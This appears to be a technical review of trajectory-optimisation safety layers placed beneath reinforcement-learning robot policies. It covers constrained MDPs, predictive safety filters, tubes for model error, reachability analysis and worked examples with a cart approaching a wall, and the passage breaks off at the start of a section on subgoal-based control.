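# Trajectory optimisation as a safety layer beneath a reinforcement-learning policy, and its effect on training stability

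## Background: learned policies, safety constraints and trajectory optimisers

A safety layer sits between a learned policy and the machine it controls, and changes unsafe actions before the machine executes them. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving rewards. In more ambitious designs, the safety layer is a trajectory optimiser, an algorithm that uses a model of the machine to plan its next stretch of motion within given limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles or a maximum joint speed. The policy is then trained only to maximise reward, while the optimiser enforces the limits. Researchers have tested this arrangement mostly on simulated robots and occasionally on real ones. Its effect on learning is harder to predict than its effect on safety. Overriding the policy could make training steadier by keeping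 the robot out of unsafe situations, or slow it down by hiding the consequences of the policy's own actions.

### Learning by trial and error

A small example from *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) illustrates most of the vocabulary. A planar robot arm with two ten-centimetre links must touch a target with its tip without hitting a round obstacle. Each attempt, or episode, lasts up to 200 steps of 0.01 seconds each. The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation at a given step: the elbow angle, the joint velocities, the position of the tip, and the positions of the target and obstacle relative to it. The action is a small change in each joint angle. After every step, the simulator returns a single number called the reward. Here it is minus the distance from tip to target, plus a bonus of 2 when the tip is within three centimetres of the target, minus a penalty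 if the arm has hit something.

The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is a function that takes in the state $s$ and gives out an action $a$, or a probability for each possible action. It is usually a neural network with weights $\theta$. Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

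The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. In a worked example from the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so quicker solutions score slightly higher.

One way to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$ is to estimate its slope with respect to the weights and take a small step uphill. This is the policy gradient method. A common form of the estimate is

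$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\Big],$$

which amounts to making an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. The formula contains no model of the arm. That is why the method works on machines whose physics nobody can write down, and also why nothing in it keeps the arm off the obstacle.

Returns vary widely between attempts, so the estimate is noisy. Most current algorithms therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that will follow a given state or a given action in that state; the latter estimate is written $Q(s,a)$. The policy update compares what happened with what the critic predicted. In the tutorial survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) credit the critic with making these "actor-critic" methods steadier and more efficient than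 plain policy gradients, though they still call them extremely data-hungry.

Algorithms also differ in which data they can use. On-policy algorithms such as PPO and TRPO update the policy using only experience that the current policy has just gathered. Off-policy algorithms such as DDPG and SAC can also learn from stored experience produced by older policies or other controllers. This difference matters when there is a safety layer, because each step then has both a proposed action, which the policy outputs, and an executed action, which reaches the robot. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that an on-policy algorithm has to record the proposed action. An off-policy algorithm may record either one, and can treat the layer's correction as an expert demonstration.

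### Putting a price on violations

Without a safety layer, the designer of the two-link arm can only penalise collisions, and the effect of a given penalty is hard to predict. Pham and colleagues tried four penalties over 15,000 episodes, averaging three runs of each. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. It went straight for the target, and if it hit something, a new episode began. With a penalty of 1,000, it collided less but stayed near its starting pose instead of moving to the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but 200 led to half as many collisions.

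The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, replaces the guessed penalty with a stated limit. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$, typically 1 for every step on which the robot breaks a rule, and asks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

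The usual way to solve it is to fold the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains. After each policy update, the algorithm updates the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_c - d)\big)$, where $\beta$ is a step size, in the notation of *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). The multiplier therefore rises while cost exceeds the budget and falls when cost is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for constraint violation and warns that the alternating updates can oscillate.

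Multiplier-based methods have two further problems. The multiplier rises only after the robot has committed violations, so the policy must have accidents before it learns to avoid them. The budget also limits only the average number of violations. Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, customarily comes with a budget of 25 violating steps per episode. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, set it to zero for their comparisons and found that the multiplier-based methods then failed to reach a reasonable reward. An engineer who needs the arm never to touch the obstacle needs a condition $g(s_t,a_t) \le 0$ that holds at every step, and trajectory optimisers accept such conditions directly.

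### What a trajectory optimiser does

Control engineers write $x$ for the state and $u$ for the action, which they call the input, and they minimise costs where reinforcement learning maximises rewards. In that notation a trajectory optimiser with a horizon of $N$ steps solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad g(x_i,u_i) \le 0, \quad x_0 = \text{current state}.$$

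The engineer supplies the model $f$, which predicts the next state, along with the cost $\ell$ and the constraints $g$. The optimiser takes the current state and returns a sequence of inputs and the states they should lead to. For the arm, that might be the next twenty joint positions, all clear of the obstacle.

How hard a trajectory optimisation problem is to solve depends on the model. If the dynamics and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, the problem is a quadratic program, which solvers handle quickly and exactly. Most robots have nonlinear dynamics. One common approach for them starts from a guessed trajectory, solves an easier approximation of the problem around it, and uses the solution as the next guess. The result may be only locally optimal, and sometimes the solver finds no acceptable trajectory.

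The robot usually executes only the first input of the plan, then measures its new state, and the optimiser solves the problem again from there. This loop is called model predictive control. Replanning corrects for small errors in the model, but each plan still fixes its later inputs without allowing for what the robot will observe on the way. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which this lowers the reward. Going "up" first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, a second "up" earns 30 and "down" earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Going "down" first earns 20 for certain. A fixed plan that begins with "up" averages 15, so the optimiser picks "down" and earns 20, although a policy that could observe the state before the second move would earn 30 every time. Replanning doesn't help because the robot has already made the wrong first move.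 The method suits machines that respond predictably, as many robots do.

Planning several steps ahead matters for safety because a robot that satisfies a constraint now may be unable to satisfy it a moment later. An arm moving fast towards an obstacle one centimetre away has not yet violated the constraint, but it may be unable to brake in time. A safety layer that checks only the next step can let the arm get into that position.

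### The assembled system

The policy receives the state and outputs a proposal, which may be an action or a subgoal (a position for the robot to head towards). The trajectory optimiser sits below the policy and turns the proposal into a trajectory that respects the constraints. The robot follows the beginning of that trajectory, in some designs through a further controller that tracks the planned path. The new state and the reward then go back to the policy and its learning algorithm. From the policy's perspective, the optimiser is part of the environment, so the learning algorithm needs no information about what happens between a proposal and the resulting state and reward. Yang and colleagues use this property to train the policy with SAC, a standard algorithm for unconstrained problems. They drop the cost budget because the optimiser already accounts for the obstacles.

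The earliest safety layers enforced constraints only one step ahead. OptLayer, which Pham and colleagues developed at IBM Research in 2017, solves a quadratic program to find the action that satisfies the constraints and is closest to the one the policy proposed. They tested it on a simulated six-joint industrial arm with 36 joint limits and 20 collision constraints, and the arm never collided during training. They then ran the trained policy on a real arm.

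Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, made the correction cheaper and learned the model from data. A small neural network $g(s)$ predicts how the action will change a safety signal $c$, such as a temperature or the closeness of a wall, over one step: $c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$. If the proposal $a$ would push the signal over its limit $C$, the layer subtracts just enough to bring it back:

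$$a^* = a - \left[\frac{g(s)^\top a + c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right]_+ g(s).$$

The subscript $+$ means that a negative value in the brackets is set to zero, so the layer leaves safe proposals unchanged. The formula is exact for the linear model when only one constraint is active at a time. On four simulated tasks, each run ten times, the constraints held throughout, and learning was much faster than without the layer. On two of the tasks, steering a spaceship between walls to a target, the same algorithm without the layer never converged, with or without penalties for going near the walls.

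Part of the gain, perhaps most of it, came from preventing episodes from ending early. In all four tasks an episode ended as soon as the robot crossed a boundary, and in the spaceship tasks the only reward was at the target, so an unprotected policy rarely reached it before the episode ended. The count of zero violations also excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied the data for the safety model, some of which could end in a violation.

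Wabersich and Zeilinger published a predictive safety filter for linear systems in 2018 and one for nonlinear systems in 2021. This type of filter changes a proposed action as little as possible while keeping a complete safe trajectory available, so it handles the case of a fast-moving arm, which a one-step check can miss.

By 2026 safety filters had become a standard topic in learning-based control. In their survey, Schoellig and colleagues treat them as one of the main ways to add guarantees to reinforcement learning, which offers none on its own. In their small demonstration, a cart learns to balance a pole while a one-step filter keeps it within a stretch of track, and the filtered learner reaches high returns in fewer interactions than the unfiltered one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports a widespread view that hard constraints during training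 hinder learning, and disputes it. The demonstration also runs against that view, but it is a single teaching example. Schoellig and colleagues call for benchmarks that compare methods on the data and prior knowledge they need as well as on task performance and safety. Such evidence is still thin, and only 38 of the 182 papers in the conference series they review came with open code.

### What counts as stable training

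"Stable" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and both are easy to confuse with safety. Training stability is how reliably training improves and converges across random seeds, without collapse, stalling or large oscillation. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the initial weights and the exploratory actions. In control theory, stability describes a machine under a given controller. A robot arm, for example, is stable if it stays close to its resting pose or returns to it after a slight nudge. Safety during training is measured by how often the robot breaks a constraint while it learns.

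Safety, stable training and stable control can each occur without the others. In one OptLayer experiment, the learning algorithm recorded only the corrected actions, and the arm never collided but also never learned to reach the target. Yang and colleagues report steadier training than competing methods, but their robots still violated some constraints during training. An arm that always settles into the right pose may hit an obstacle on the way.

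*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) provides the most careful set of measures for training stability. Five of these measures apply during training.

| Measure | Calculation | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within a run | Interquartile range of the changes in return, over a sliding window | Jitter around the trend |
| Worst short-term drop | Average of the worst changes from one evaluation to the next | Sudden collapse |
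| Worst long-term drop | Average of the largest falls below the best return so far | Gradual loss of a learned skill |
| Spread across runs | Interquartile range of smoothed returns at the same point in training | Dependence on the seed |
| Worst runs | Average final return of the poorest runs | Runs that never learn |

Chan and colleagues prefer these measures of spread to the standard deviation because returns often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level, and an average over such runs describes none of them. They also found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. Their measures are still used, for instance in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026).

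The random seed alone can greatly affect how well a policy learns. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), runs with the same task, network and update rule finished with success rates from about 0.26 to 0.67. Experiments with safety layers have often used few seeds. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained each method four times. If one of four runs fails to learn, it is impossible to tell whether such failures are common or rare.

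Many studies report how much experience a method needs to reach a fixed return. This measures sample efficiency rather than stability, since a method can learn quickly on average and still be erratic. On the six-joint arm, Pham and colleagues counted the episodes needed to reach an average reward of 700. Training took 5,350 episodes without the safety layer. With it, training took 4,950 episodes when the algorithm learned from proposed actions alone, and 3,250 when it learned from both proposed and corrected actions, with a penalty for unsafe proposals. The layer added about four milliseconds to each step, so the 4,950-episode version took longer than unprotected training, at 8 hours 49 minutes against 7 hours 53 minutes. The 3,250-episode version took 5 hours 48 minutes. The version that learned only from corrected actions never reached 700, so it has no episode count. Averages of this kind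 hide such failures unless researchers also report how many runs reached the target.

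## Projecting a proposal onto a safe trajectory

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write the predictive safety filter as a trajectory optimisation problem. Given the current state and the policy's proposal $u^{\text{prop}}$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u^{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = \text{current state}, \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad g(x_i,u_i) \le 0, \quad x_N \in \mathcal{S}_f.$$

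The objective measures only the distance between the proposal and the first planned input. The optimiser plans the later inputs to show that the robot can continue safely. If the proposal has a safe continuation, the minimum is zero and the robot executes the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, the robot executes the closest first input that has one. The optimiser replans at every step, as in model predictive control.

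The starting state, the model $f$ and the limits $g$ have the same roles as in any trajectory optimiser. State limits keep the plan clear of obstacles. Input limits matter just as much, because without them the optimiser could plan to approach a wall at full speed and brake arbitrarily hard in the last centimetre.

The condition $x_N \in \mathcal{S}_f$ is meant to keep the system safe after the plan ends. Without it, a two-second plan could finish with the robot just short of the wall and still moving. $\mathcal{S}_f$ is the terminal safe set, the states from which a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a wheeled robot, it can be all stationary states away from obstacles, with a backup controller that does nothing. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* that an aircraft cannot stop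 in mid-air but can circle.

The terminal set can be small, since the filter also counts as safe any state from which the robot can reach that set in $N$ steps. Other filters need a description of the whole safe region in advance. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe states on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A control barrier function describes the safe region with a formula, which is quick to evaluate but hard to find for a nonlinear machine. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, the predictive filter avoids most of this preparation but must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

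### A cart approaching a wall

A cart on a straight track shows how the filter differs from a one-step check. The cart is at 5 m and moves at 2 m/s towards a wall at 10 m. Each step lasts one second, during which the acceleration $a$ is constant and lies between −1 and +1 m/s². From position $p$ and speed $v$, one step leads to

$$p' = p + v + \tfrac{a}{2}, \qquad v' = v + a.$$

The policy proposes +1. A check of the next position alone accepts this proposal because 5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7.5 m is short of the wall. The cart now moves at 3 m/s and has 2.5 m left, but even with full braking it would need 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.5 m to stop. If the policy proposes +1 again, the check replaces it with −1, the only input that keeps the next position within the limit, at 7.5 + 3 − 0.5 = 10 m. The cart reaches the wall at 2 m/s with its brakes fully on.

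Now suppose every plan must end at rest, no further than 10 m, and the cart may not reverse. The answer depends on how many inputs the filter plans.

With two inputs, the cart has to lose 2 m/s in two steps, so both inputs must be −1. The filter returns −1, and the plan stops at 7 m.

With three inputs, the sum must still be −2. The largest possible first input is 0, followed by −1 and −1. The planned positions are 7, 8.5 and 9 m, and the filter returns 0.

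With four, the cart would have time to accelerate at +1 and then brake for three seconds, but it would stop at 12 m. The wall is now what limits the first input. Call that input $a$ and suppose it lies between 0 and 1. The shortest stop after it uses −1, −1 and $-a$, and the cart comes to rest at

$$5 + \left(2 + \tfrac{a}{2}\right) + (1.5 + a) + (0.5 + a) + \tfrac{a}{2} = 9 + 3a.$$

This position must not exceed 10, so $a$ can be at most 1/3, and the filter returns 1/3. Planning more than four inputs would not change this result, because the cart already brakes as hard as it can.

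| Planned inputs | Executed action | Rest of the plan | Planned stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 7 m |
| 3 | 0 | −1, −1 | 9 m |
| 4 | 1/3 | −1, −1, −1/3 | 10 m |

The two shorter plans brake much harder than the wall requires. A cart that must be at rest after $N$ steps has $N-1$ seconds left to stop after the first input, so its speed at that point cannot exceed $N-1$ m/s, however far away the wall is. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same drawback of requiring rest at the end of a plan. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) names short horizons and uncertain models as the main sources of overcautious intervention.

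The ban on reversing also matters. If the cart may reverse, a filter that plans five inputs returns 0.4, the first input of the plan 0.4, −1, −1, −1, 0.6. The planned positions are 7.2, 9.1, 10, 9.9 and 9.6 m, all within the limit. But the cart reaches 10 m still moving forwards at 0.4 m/s and travels another 8 cm before it turns back. The optimiser misses the collision because it checks positions only at whole seconds. A real filter needs either a safety margin or a check that covers the time between steps.

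### Why a safe plan remains available

A filter is of little use if it finds a safe plan now but cannot find one a second later. Recursive feasibility means that if the optimiser finds a safe trajectory at one step, it can also find one at the next. The proof constructs the next plan from the current one.

Suppose the optimiser has found a plan of $N$ inputs that satisfies every limit and ends in the terminal safe set. The robot executes the first input and, if the model is exact, arrives at the second state of the plan. From there, the remaining $N-1$ inputs still satisfy every limit and lead to the terminal set. Appending the backup controller's input for the final state restores the plan to $N$ inputs. If the backup controller respects the limits and keeps the state inside the terminal set, the extended plan satisfies all the constraints. A plan therefore exists at the next step and, by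 the same argument, at every later one.

For the cart, the plan 1/3, −1, −1, −1/3 becomes −1, −1, −1/3, 0. If the policy keeps proposing +1, this is also the only plan that satisfies the constraints, so the filter returns −1, −1 and −1/3 in turn. The cart then rests at the limit while the policy keeps proposing +1.

The policy's proposal appears in the objective but not in the constraints, so even a bad proposal cannot make the problem unsolvable. This is why the filter can protect a robot whose policy starts with random weights. The filter must still find a first plan, though. A filter that plans only one input cannot find one for the cart at 2 m/s, because the cart cannot stop in one second.

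The argument also needs the terminal set to be invariant, meaning that the system never leaves it under the backup controller. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow terminal sets without this property. In their simulated example, a learning controller uses a motor to swing a pendulum upright while keeping its angle between −60 and 185 degrees, where 0 is straight down. The terminal set contains angles within 30 degrees of straight down and speeds up to 30 degrees per second, and the backup controller switches the motor off. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still moving outwards leaves this set before it swings back, though it stays within the permitted angles. The appended input might therefore take the pendulum outside the terminal set, and the full-length problem might have no solution. If it has none, the filter solves the problem again with $N-1$ inputs, then $N-2$, and so on. The remainder of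 the old plan always satisfies the shorter problem. If the horizon reaches zero, the pendulum is in the terminal set and the backup controller takes over.

### Tubes for bounded model error

If the model is inexact, the robot does not arrive at the planned state, and the old plan may no longer be safe from where it is. The usual remedy is to bound the error and plan with enough margin to cover it. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) does this for systems of the form $x' = Ax + Bu + w$, where $w$ is an unknown disturbance from a known bounded set.

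The optimiser plans nominal states $z_i$ and nominal inputs $v_i$ as if there were no disturbance. The robot then adds feedback that pulls it back towards the plan:

$$u = v + K(x - z).$$

The error $e = x - z$ then follows $e' = (A + BK)e + w$. If the feedback is stabilising, there is a set $\Omega$ that the error never leaves once it is inside. Copies of $\Omega$ placed around each planned state form a tube, and the real state stays in the tube for any disturbance within its bounds. To keep the whole tube within the limits, the optimiser shrinks the state limits by $\Omega$ and the input limits by $K\Omega$, the control effort that the feedback may need.

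Suppose feedback keeps the cart within 0.25 m of its plan, using up to 0.1 m/s² of acceleration. The planned stopping point must then be no farther than 9.75 m, and planned braking can't exceed 0.9 m/s². If the plan starts from the cart's measured state and has four inputs, its stopping point moves from $9 + 3a$ to $9.3 + 3a$, and the largest permitted first input falls from 1/3 to 0.15. Most of this reduction comes from the weaker planned braking, and the rest comes from the distance margin.

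The practical difficulty is estimating $\Omega$. In one simulation, Wabersich and Zeilinger controlled a mass on a spring using a model whose parameters were 20 per cent off. They computed the tube from 600 measured transitions and estimated a 0.97 probability that it was wide enough. The filter changed the proposed input only near the edge of the safe region. Without the filter, the same inputs broke the limits within the first few steps. They also showed how to make such a filter less cautious over time by enlarging its terminal set. If the problem is convex, the set can include every state the filter has certified and any weighted average of those states. With a ten-step horizon, the terminal set covered a large part of the state space after 115 steps.

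For nonlinear systems they tighten the limits progressively along the plan. A limit of 1 becomes $1 - \epsilon_i$ at planned step $i$, with

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the margin and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can remove a deviation. The pendulum filter used $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\rho = 0.99$ and 20 planned steps. By that formula, the limits shrink by 2 per cent one step ahead and by about 38 per cent at the end of the plan, so the upper limit of 185 degrees falls to about 181 and then 114 degrees. The pendulum can still swing upright, because the heavy tightening applies only to the late part of the plan, when the pendulum is on its way back down.

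A further constraint keeps the plan in regions where the data support the model. In the simulation, the pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. The accompanying theorem guarantees safety at all times with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough and the first problem has a solution. The theorem does not specify how small the error must be, only that a sufficient bound exists, and Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margins for the pendulum by simulation.

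A guarantee that holds with a given probability over all time steps together is stronger than one that holds with the same probability at each step. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) uses tubes that contain the true state with a chosen probability at each step. If that probability is 99 per cent and errors are independent, the state would stay in the tube for 100 consecutive steps only about 37 per cent of the time. Neither kind of guarantee holds when an error exceeds the assumed bound, but *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery mode with softened constraints for that case.

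### Comparing several future inputs

The basic filter makes the smallest correction now, even if that requires a large one a second later. For the cart, it permits 1/3 and must then impose −1 when the policy proposes +1. On a real robot this can cause chattering, in which the policy repeatedly drives the robot towards a limit and the filter reverses it. Rapid reversals are inefficient and also a safety problem, because the model and its error bound may not hold when the input changes that fast.

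Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, add the corrections expected over the next $M$ steps to the cost:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j\,\|\hat u_j - u_j\|^2.$$

Here $\hat u_j$ is the action that the policy is likely to propose $j$ steps from now, and the weights $w_j$ can make distant corrections count for less. The filter predicts these actions by running the policy on the model for $M$ steps. The constraints do not change, so the proof of recursive feasibility applies unchanged.

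Suppose the cart from the earlier example has four planned inputs, $M = 2$, equal weights and a policy that always proposes +1. To stop in time, its first two inputs must now satisfy $3u_0 + 2u_1 \le -1$. The closest pair to (1, 1) that does so is about (−0.38, 0.08). The one-step filter would have returned 1/3 and planned −1 next. The multi-step filter brakes earlier and avoids that hard correction.

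Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the idea on a small quadrotor following a path that led beyond its position limits. With $M = 10$, the average oscillation near the limit fell from 16.3 to 3.6 cm and the largest single correction fell by about a third, but the filter intervened on 194 of 497 steps instead of 76. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, the solver needed about 7 per cent more time with $M = 2$ and 60 per cent more with $M = 10$. The quadrotor results come from five flights per setting with a conventional controller, but the simulations also included policies trained with PPO and SAC.

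The predictions come from simulating the policy without the filter, so once the filter intervenes, they describe proposals for states that the robot will not visit. Decreasing weights limit the effect of this mismatch. The method requires a controller that the filter can query in advance, which rules out a human operator.

### Actions, input sequences and manoeuvres

Safety layers differ in what they compare with the proposal, and the simplest compare single actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) distinguishes the inputs that satisfy the constraints now from the set $\mathbb{S}(x)$ of inputs that keep safety possible at all future times. For the cart at 5 m, every input from −1 to +1 satisfies the constraints for the next step, but $\mathbb{S}(x)$ runs only from −1 to 1/3. OptLayer and the layer of Dalal and colleagues project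 onto the inputs that are safe for the next step. The basic predictive filter also projects a single action, but onto an approximation of $\mathbb{S}(x)$, which it never has to compute explicitly. Any such projection also alters the gradients the policy learns from.

Other layers, such as the multi-step filter, compare whole sequences. Selim and colleagues, in their black-box reachability work, run the policy on a learned model of the environment to predict a full sequence of actions, then adjust the sequence until it avoids all obstacles. *Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers* (2024) uses a cruder method for simulated racing cars. If the policy's trajectory is infeasible, the layer generates a fixed set of alternatives, discards the infeasible ones and picks the one with the smallest squared distance to the original over its whole length.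 No solver has to converge, but the car can only follow trajectories in the set.

Comparing whole action sequences makes sense when the policy has a coherent plan, because the safe trajectory with the closest first action may be a quite different manoeuvre. But when the predicted later actions are unreliable, the layer may change a harmless first action to stay close to an inaccurate forecast.

A third approach replaces the individual inputs with a few parameters that describe a complete manoeuvre. In *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020), each value of a parameter $k$ defines a full motion of a robot arm that ends at rest, and the optimiser treats obstacles as constraints on $k$. For the cart, $k$ could be the acceleration during the first second, followed by the hardest possible braking. The optimiser then chooses one variable rather than four, and every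 candidate ends in a stop. However, the robot can perform only manoeuvres that the parameters can describe. A policy above such a layer can propose a value of $k$, or a subgoal, instead of a motor command.

### Checking every state the robot could reach

Reachability-based layers check whether a plan's reachable set touches an obstacle. This set contains every state the robot could be in while it carries out the plan, given the uncertainty in its position, its model and outside disturbances. If the set touches no obstacle, the robot cannot collide while following the plan. Computing the set exactly is usually impossible, so the algorithms compute a somewhat larger one. The layer therefore rejects some safe plans but accepts no unsafe ones, as long as the assumed bounds on the uncertainty are right.

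Testing one candidate after another is slow. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, compute the reachable set for all available inputs at once and keep track of which input leads where. The cart shows how this works. With first input $k$ between 0 and 1 and a stopping error of up to 0.25 m, the cart stops at

$$9 + 3k + 0.25\beta, \qquad -1 \le \beta \le 1.$$

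The layer may choose $k$, but $\beta$ is up to chance. The manoeuvre is safe only if the stopping point is within 10 m for every $\beta$, including the worst case $\beta = 1$. This gives $9 + 3k + 0.25 \le 10$, so $k$ can be at most 0.25. (The margin is the same as in the tube example, but here no braking power is held back for feedback.)

For a nonlinear robot, the expression becomes a polynomial with many terms, and the condition has to hold for every obstacle throughout the plan. Kochdumper and colleagues derive constraints on the input from these polynomials and use mixed-integer optimisation to find the closest safe input. They need a mixed-integer solver because the robot avoids an obstacle with several sides by staying beyond any one of them, and the solver has to choose which. An earlier method, the Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard, looks for a safe choice by random sampling,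 which according to Kochdumper and colleagues often finds none when the action has many components.

Reachable sets can also include the movements of people. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), a layer beneath the policy computes everywhere a nearby person could move and compares this with the intended path of a robot arm. The arm executes the next piece of that path only if it can then brake to a stop without a collision. If the layer cannot verify this, the arm follows the braking trajectory that the layer verified one step earlier.

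A continuous-time reachable set would catch the cart that strays 8 cm past the limit between two checks. The black-box method of Selim and colleagues uses reachable sets too, but it works in discrete time and could miss such a violation. It also assumes stationary obstacles and perfect perception of the surroundings.

### Local solutions and missed deadlines

How well the guarantee holds in practice depends on the solver, whose task depends on whether the problem is convex. In a convex problem, any weighted average of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, and a plan that no small change can improve is the best overall. The predictive filter's problem is a convex quadratic program if the model and limits are linear and the terminal set has flat sides, as in the cart example. Nonlinear dynamics generally make the problem nonconvex. A single obstacle on a flat floor also does so, because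 a robot can pass it on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths goes through it.

A plan that is only locally optimal does not in itself endanger the robot, because the safety argument depends on the plan satisfying the constraints, not on it being the closest such plan to the proposal. However, intervention is no longer guaranteed to be minimal. The solver may make a larger correction than necessary, or alter a proposal that was already safe.

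The robot may also get stuck. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car that could park in any of four spaces, with a separate SAC policy trained for each. One filter stayed as close as possible to the policy's currently preferred manoeuvre. When a wall blocked that side, the car avoided the wall but did not reach a parking space in any of 50 runs. Their proposed filter scores a trajectory against all four manoeuvres at once, so the solver can move from a blocked one to an open one. Over 100 runs, half of them with the wall, the car parked in 98 with ten planned steps and in 99 with twenty, and it never collided. The solver still found only local solutions, and in the one failure with twenty steps the car stalled near an obstacle. The filter also has no terminal safe set, which a heavier vehicle would need. The simulated car could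 do without one because the model lets it go from full speed to standstill in a single step of 0.1 seconds.

The problem is more serious when the solver returns no acceptable plan before the robot has to act. A half-finished plan may violate the constraints, so the robot needs a fallback that it verified earlier. It can use the one from the recursive feasibility proof, which is the rest of the previous plan followed by the backup controller. The linear filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger follows this stored plan, with feedback to keep the robot inside the tube. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) give their solver a time limit and switch to a failsafe manoeuvre if it finds no plan. Such a fallback keeps the robot safe after a missed deadline, at least while the model's error bounds hold. But it slows the robot's progress,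 and a robot whose solver often fails will spend much of its time braking.

The nonlinear version by Wabersich and Zeilinger is less secure on this point. When the full problem has no solution, the filter has to solve a shorter one. Their theorem shows that the shorter problem has a solution but does not ensure that a local solver will find it in time. If the model is exact, the solver can start from the rest of the old plan, which is already a solution. If the model is inexact, the proof constructs a solution using a tracking controller that the filter does not contain. To make the guarantee hold in practice, an engineer would have to add that controller or another verified way to stop.

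Some planners build the time limit into their design. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints* (2023), the robot follows one trajectory while the optimiser computes the next, starting from the state the robot will have reached by then. Each trajectory ends with a braking manoeuvre, which the robot can carry out if the next trajectory is not ready.

A safety layer can also work without an optimiser. Model predictive shielding simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup policy, and executes the backup if the simulation ends in an unsafe state. For the cart with full braking as backup, the proposal +1 leads to a stop at 12 m, so the shield rejects it and executes −1, although 1/3 would have been safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) attributes much of this caution to simulating the switch to the backup at a single fixed time. A robot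 may have no valid backup manoeuvre after one second but a good one after three, once it has passed an obstacle. A related method, gatekeeper, therefore tries several switching times. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) explains that the method keeps following the last verified trajectory when no new candidate passes the test. Each test is a simulation of predictable length, which makes deadlines easier to meet, but the robot can choose only among the combinations of proposal and backup that the filter has tried.

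## Letting the policy choose a subgoal and the optimiser choose the path

When the policy proposes a subgoal instead of a motor command, the optimiser plans the whole path to it. Brito, Everett and colleagues (2021), in *Where to go next*, used this arrangement in simulated crowds, with a trained policy recommending subgoals to a model predictive controller. Their robot collided less often than robots using earlier predictive controllers, and it was faster and safer than robots controlled by a learned policy alone.

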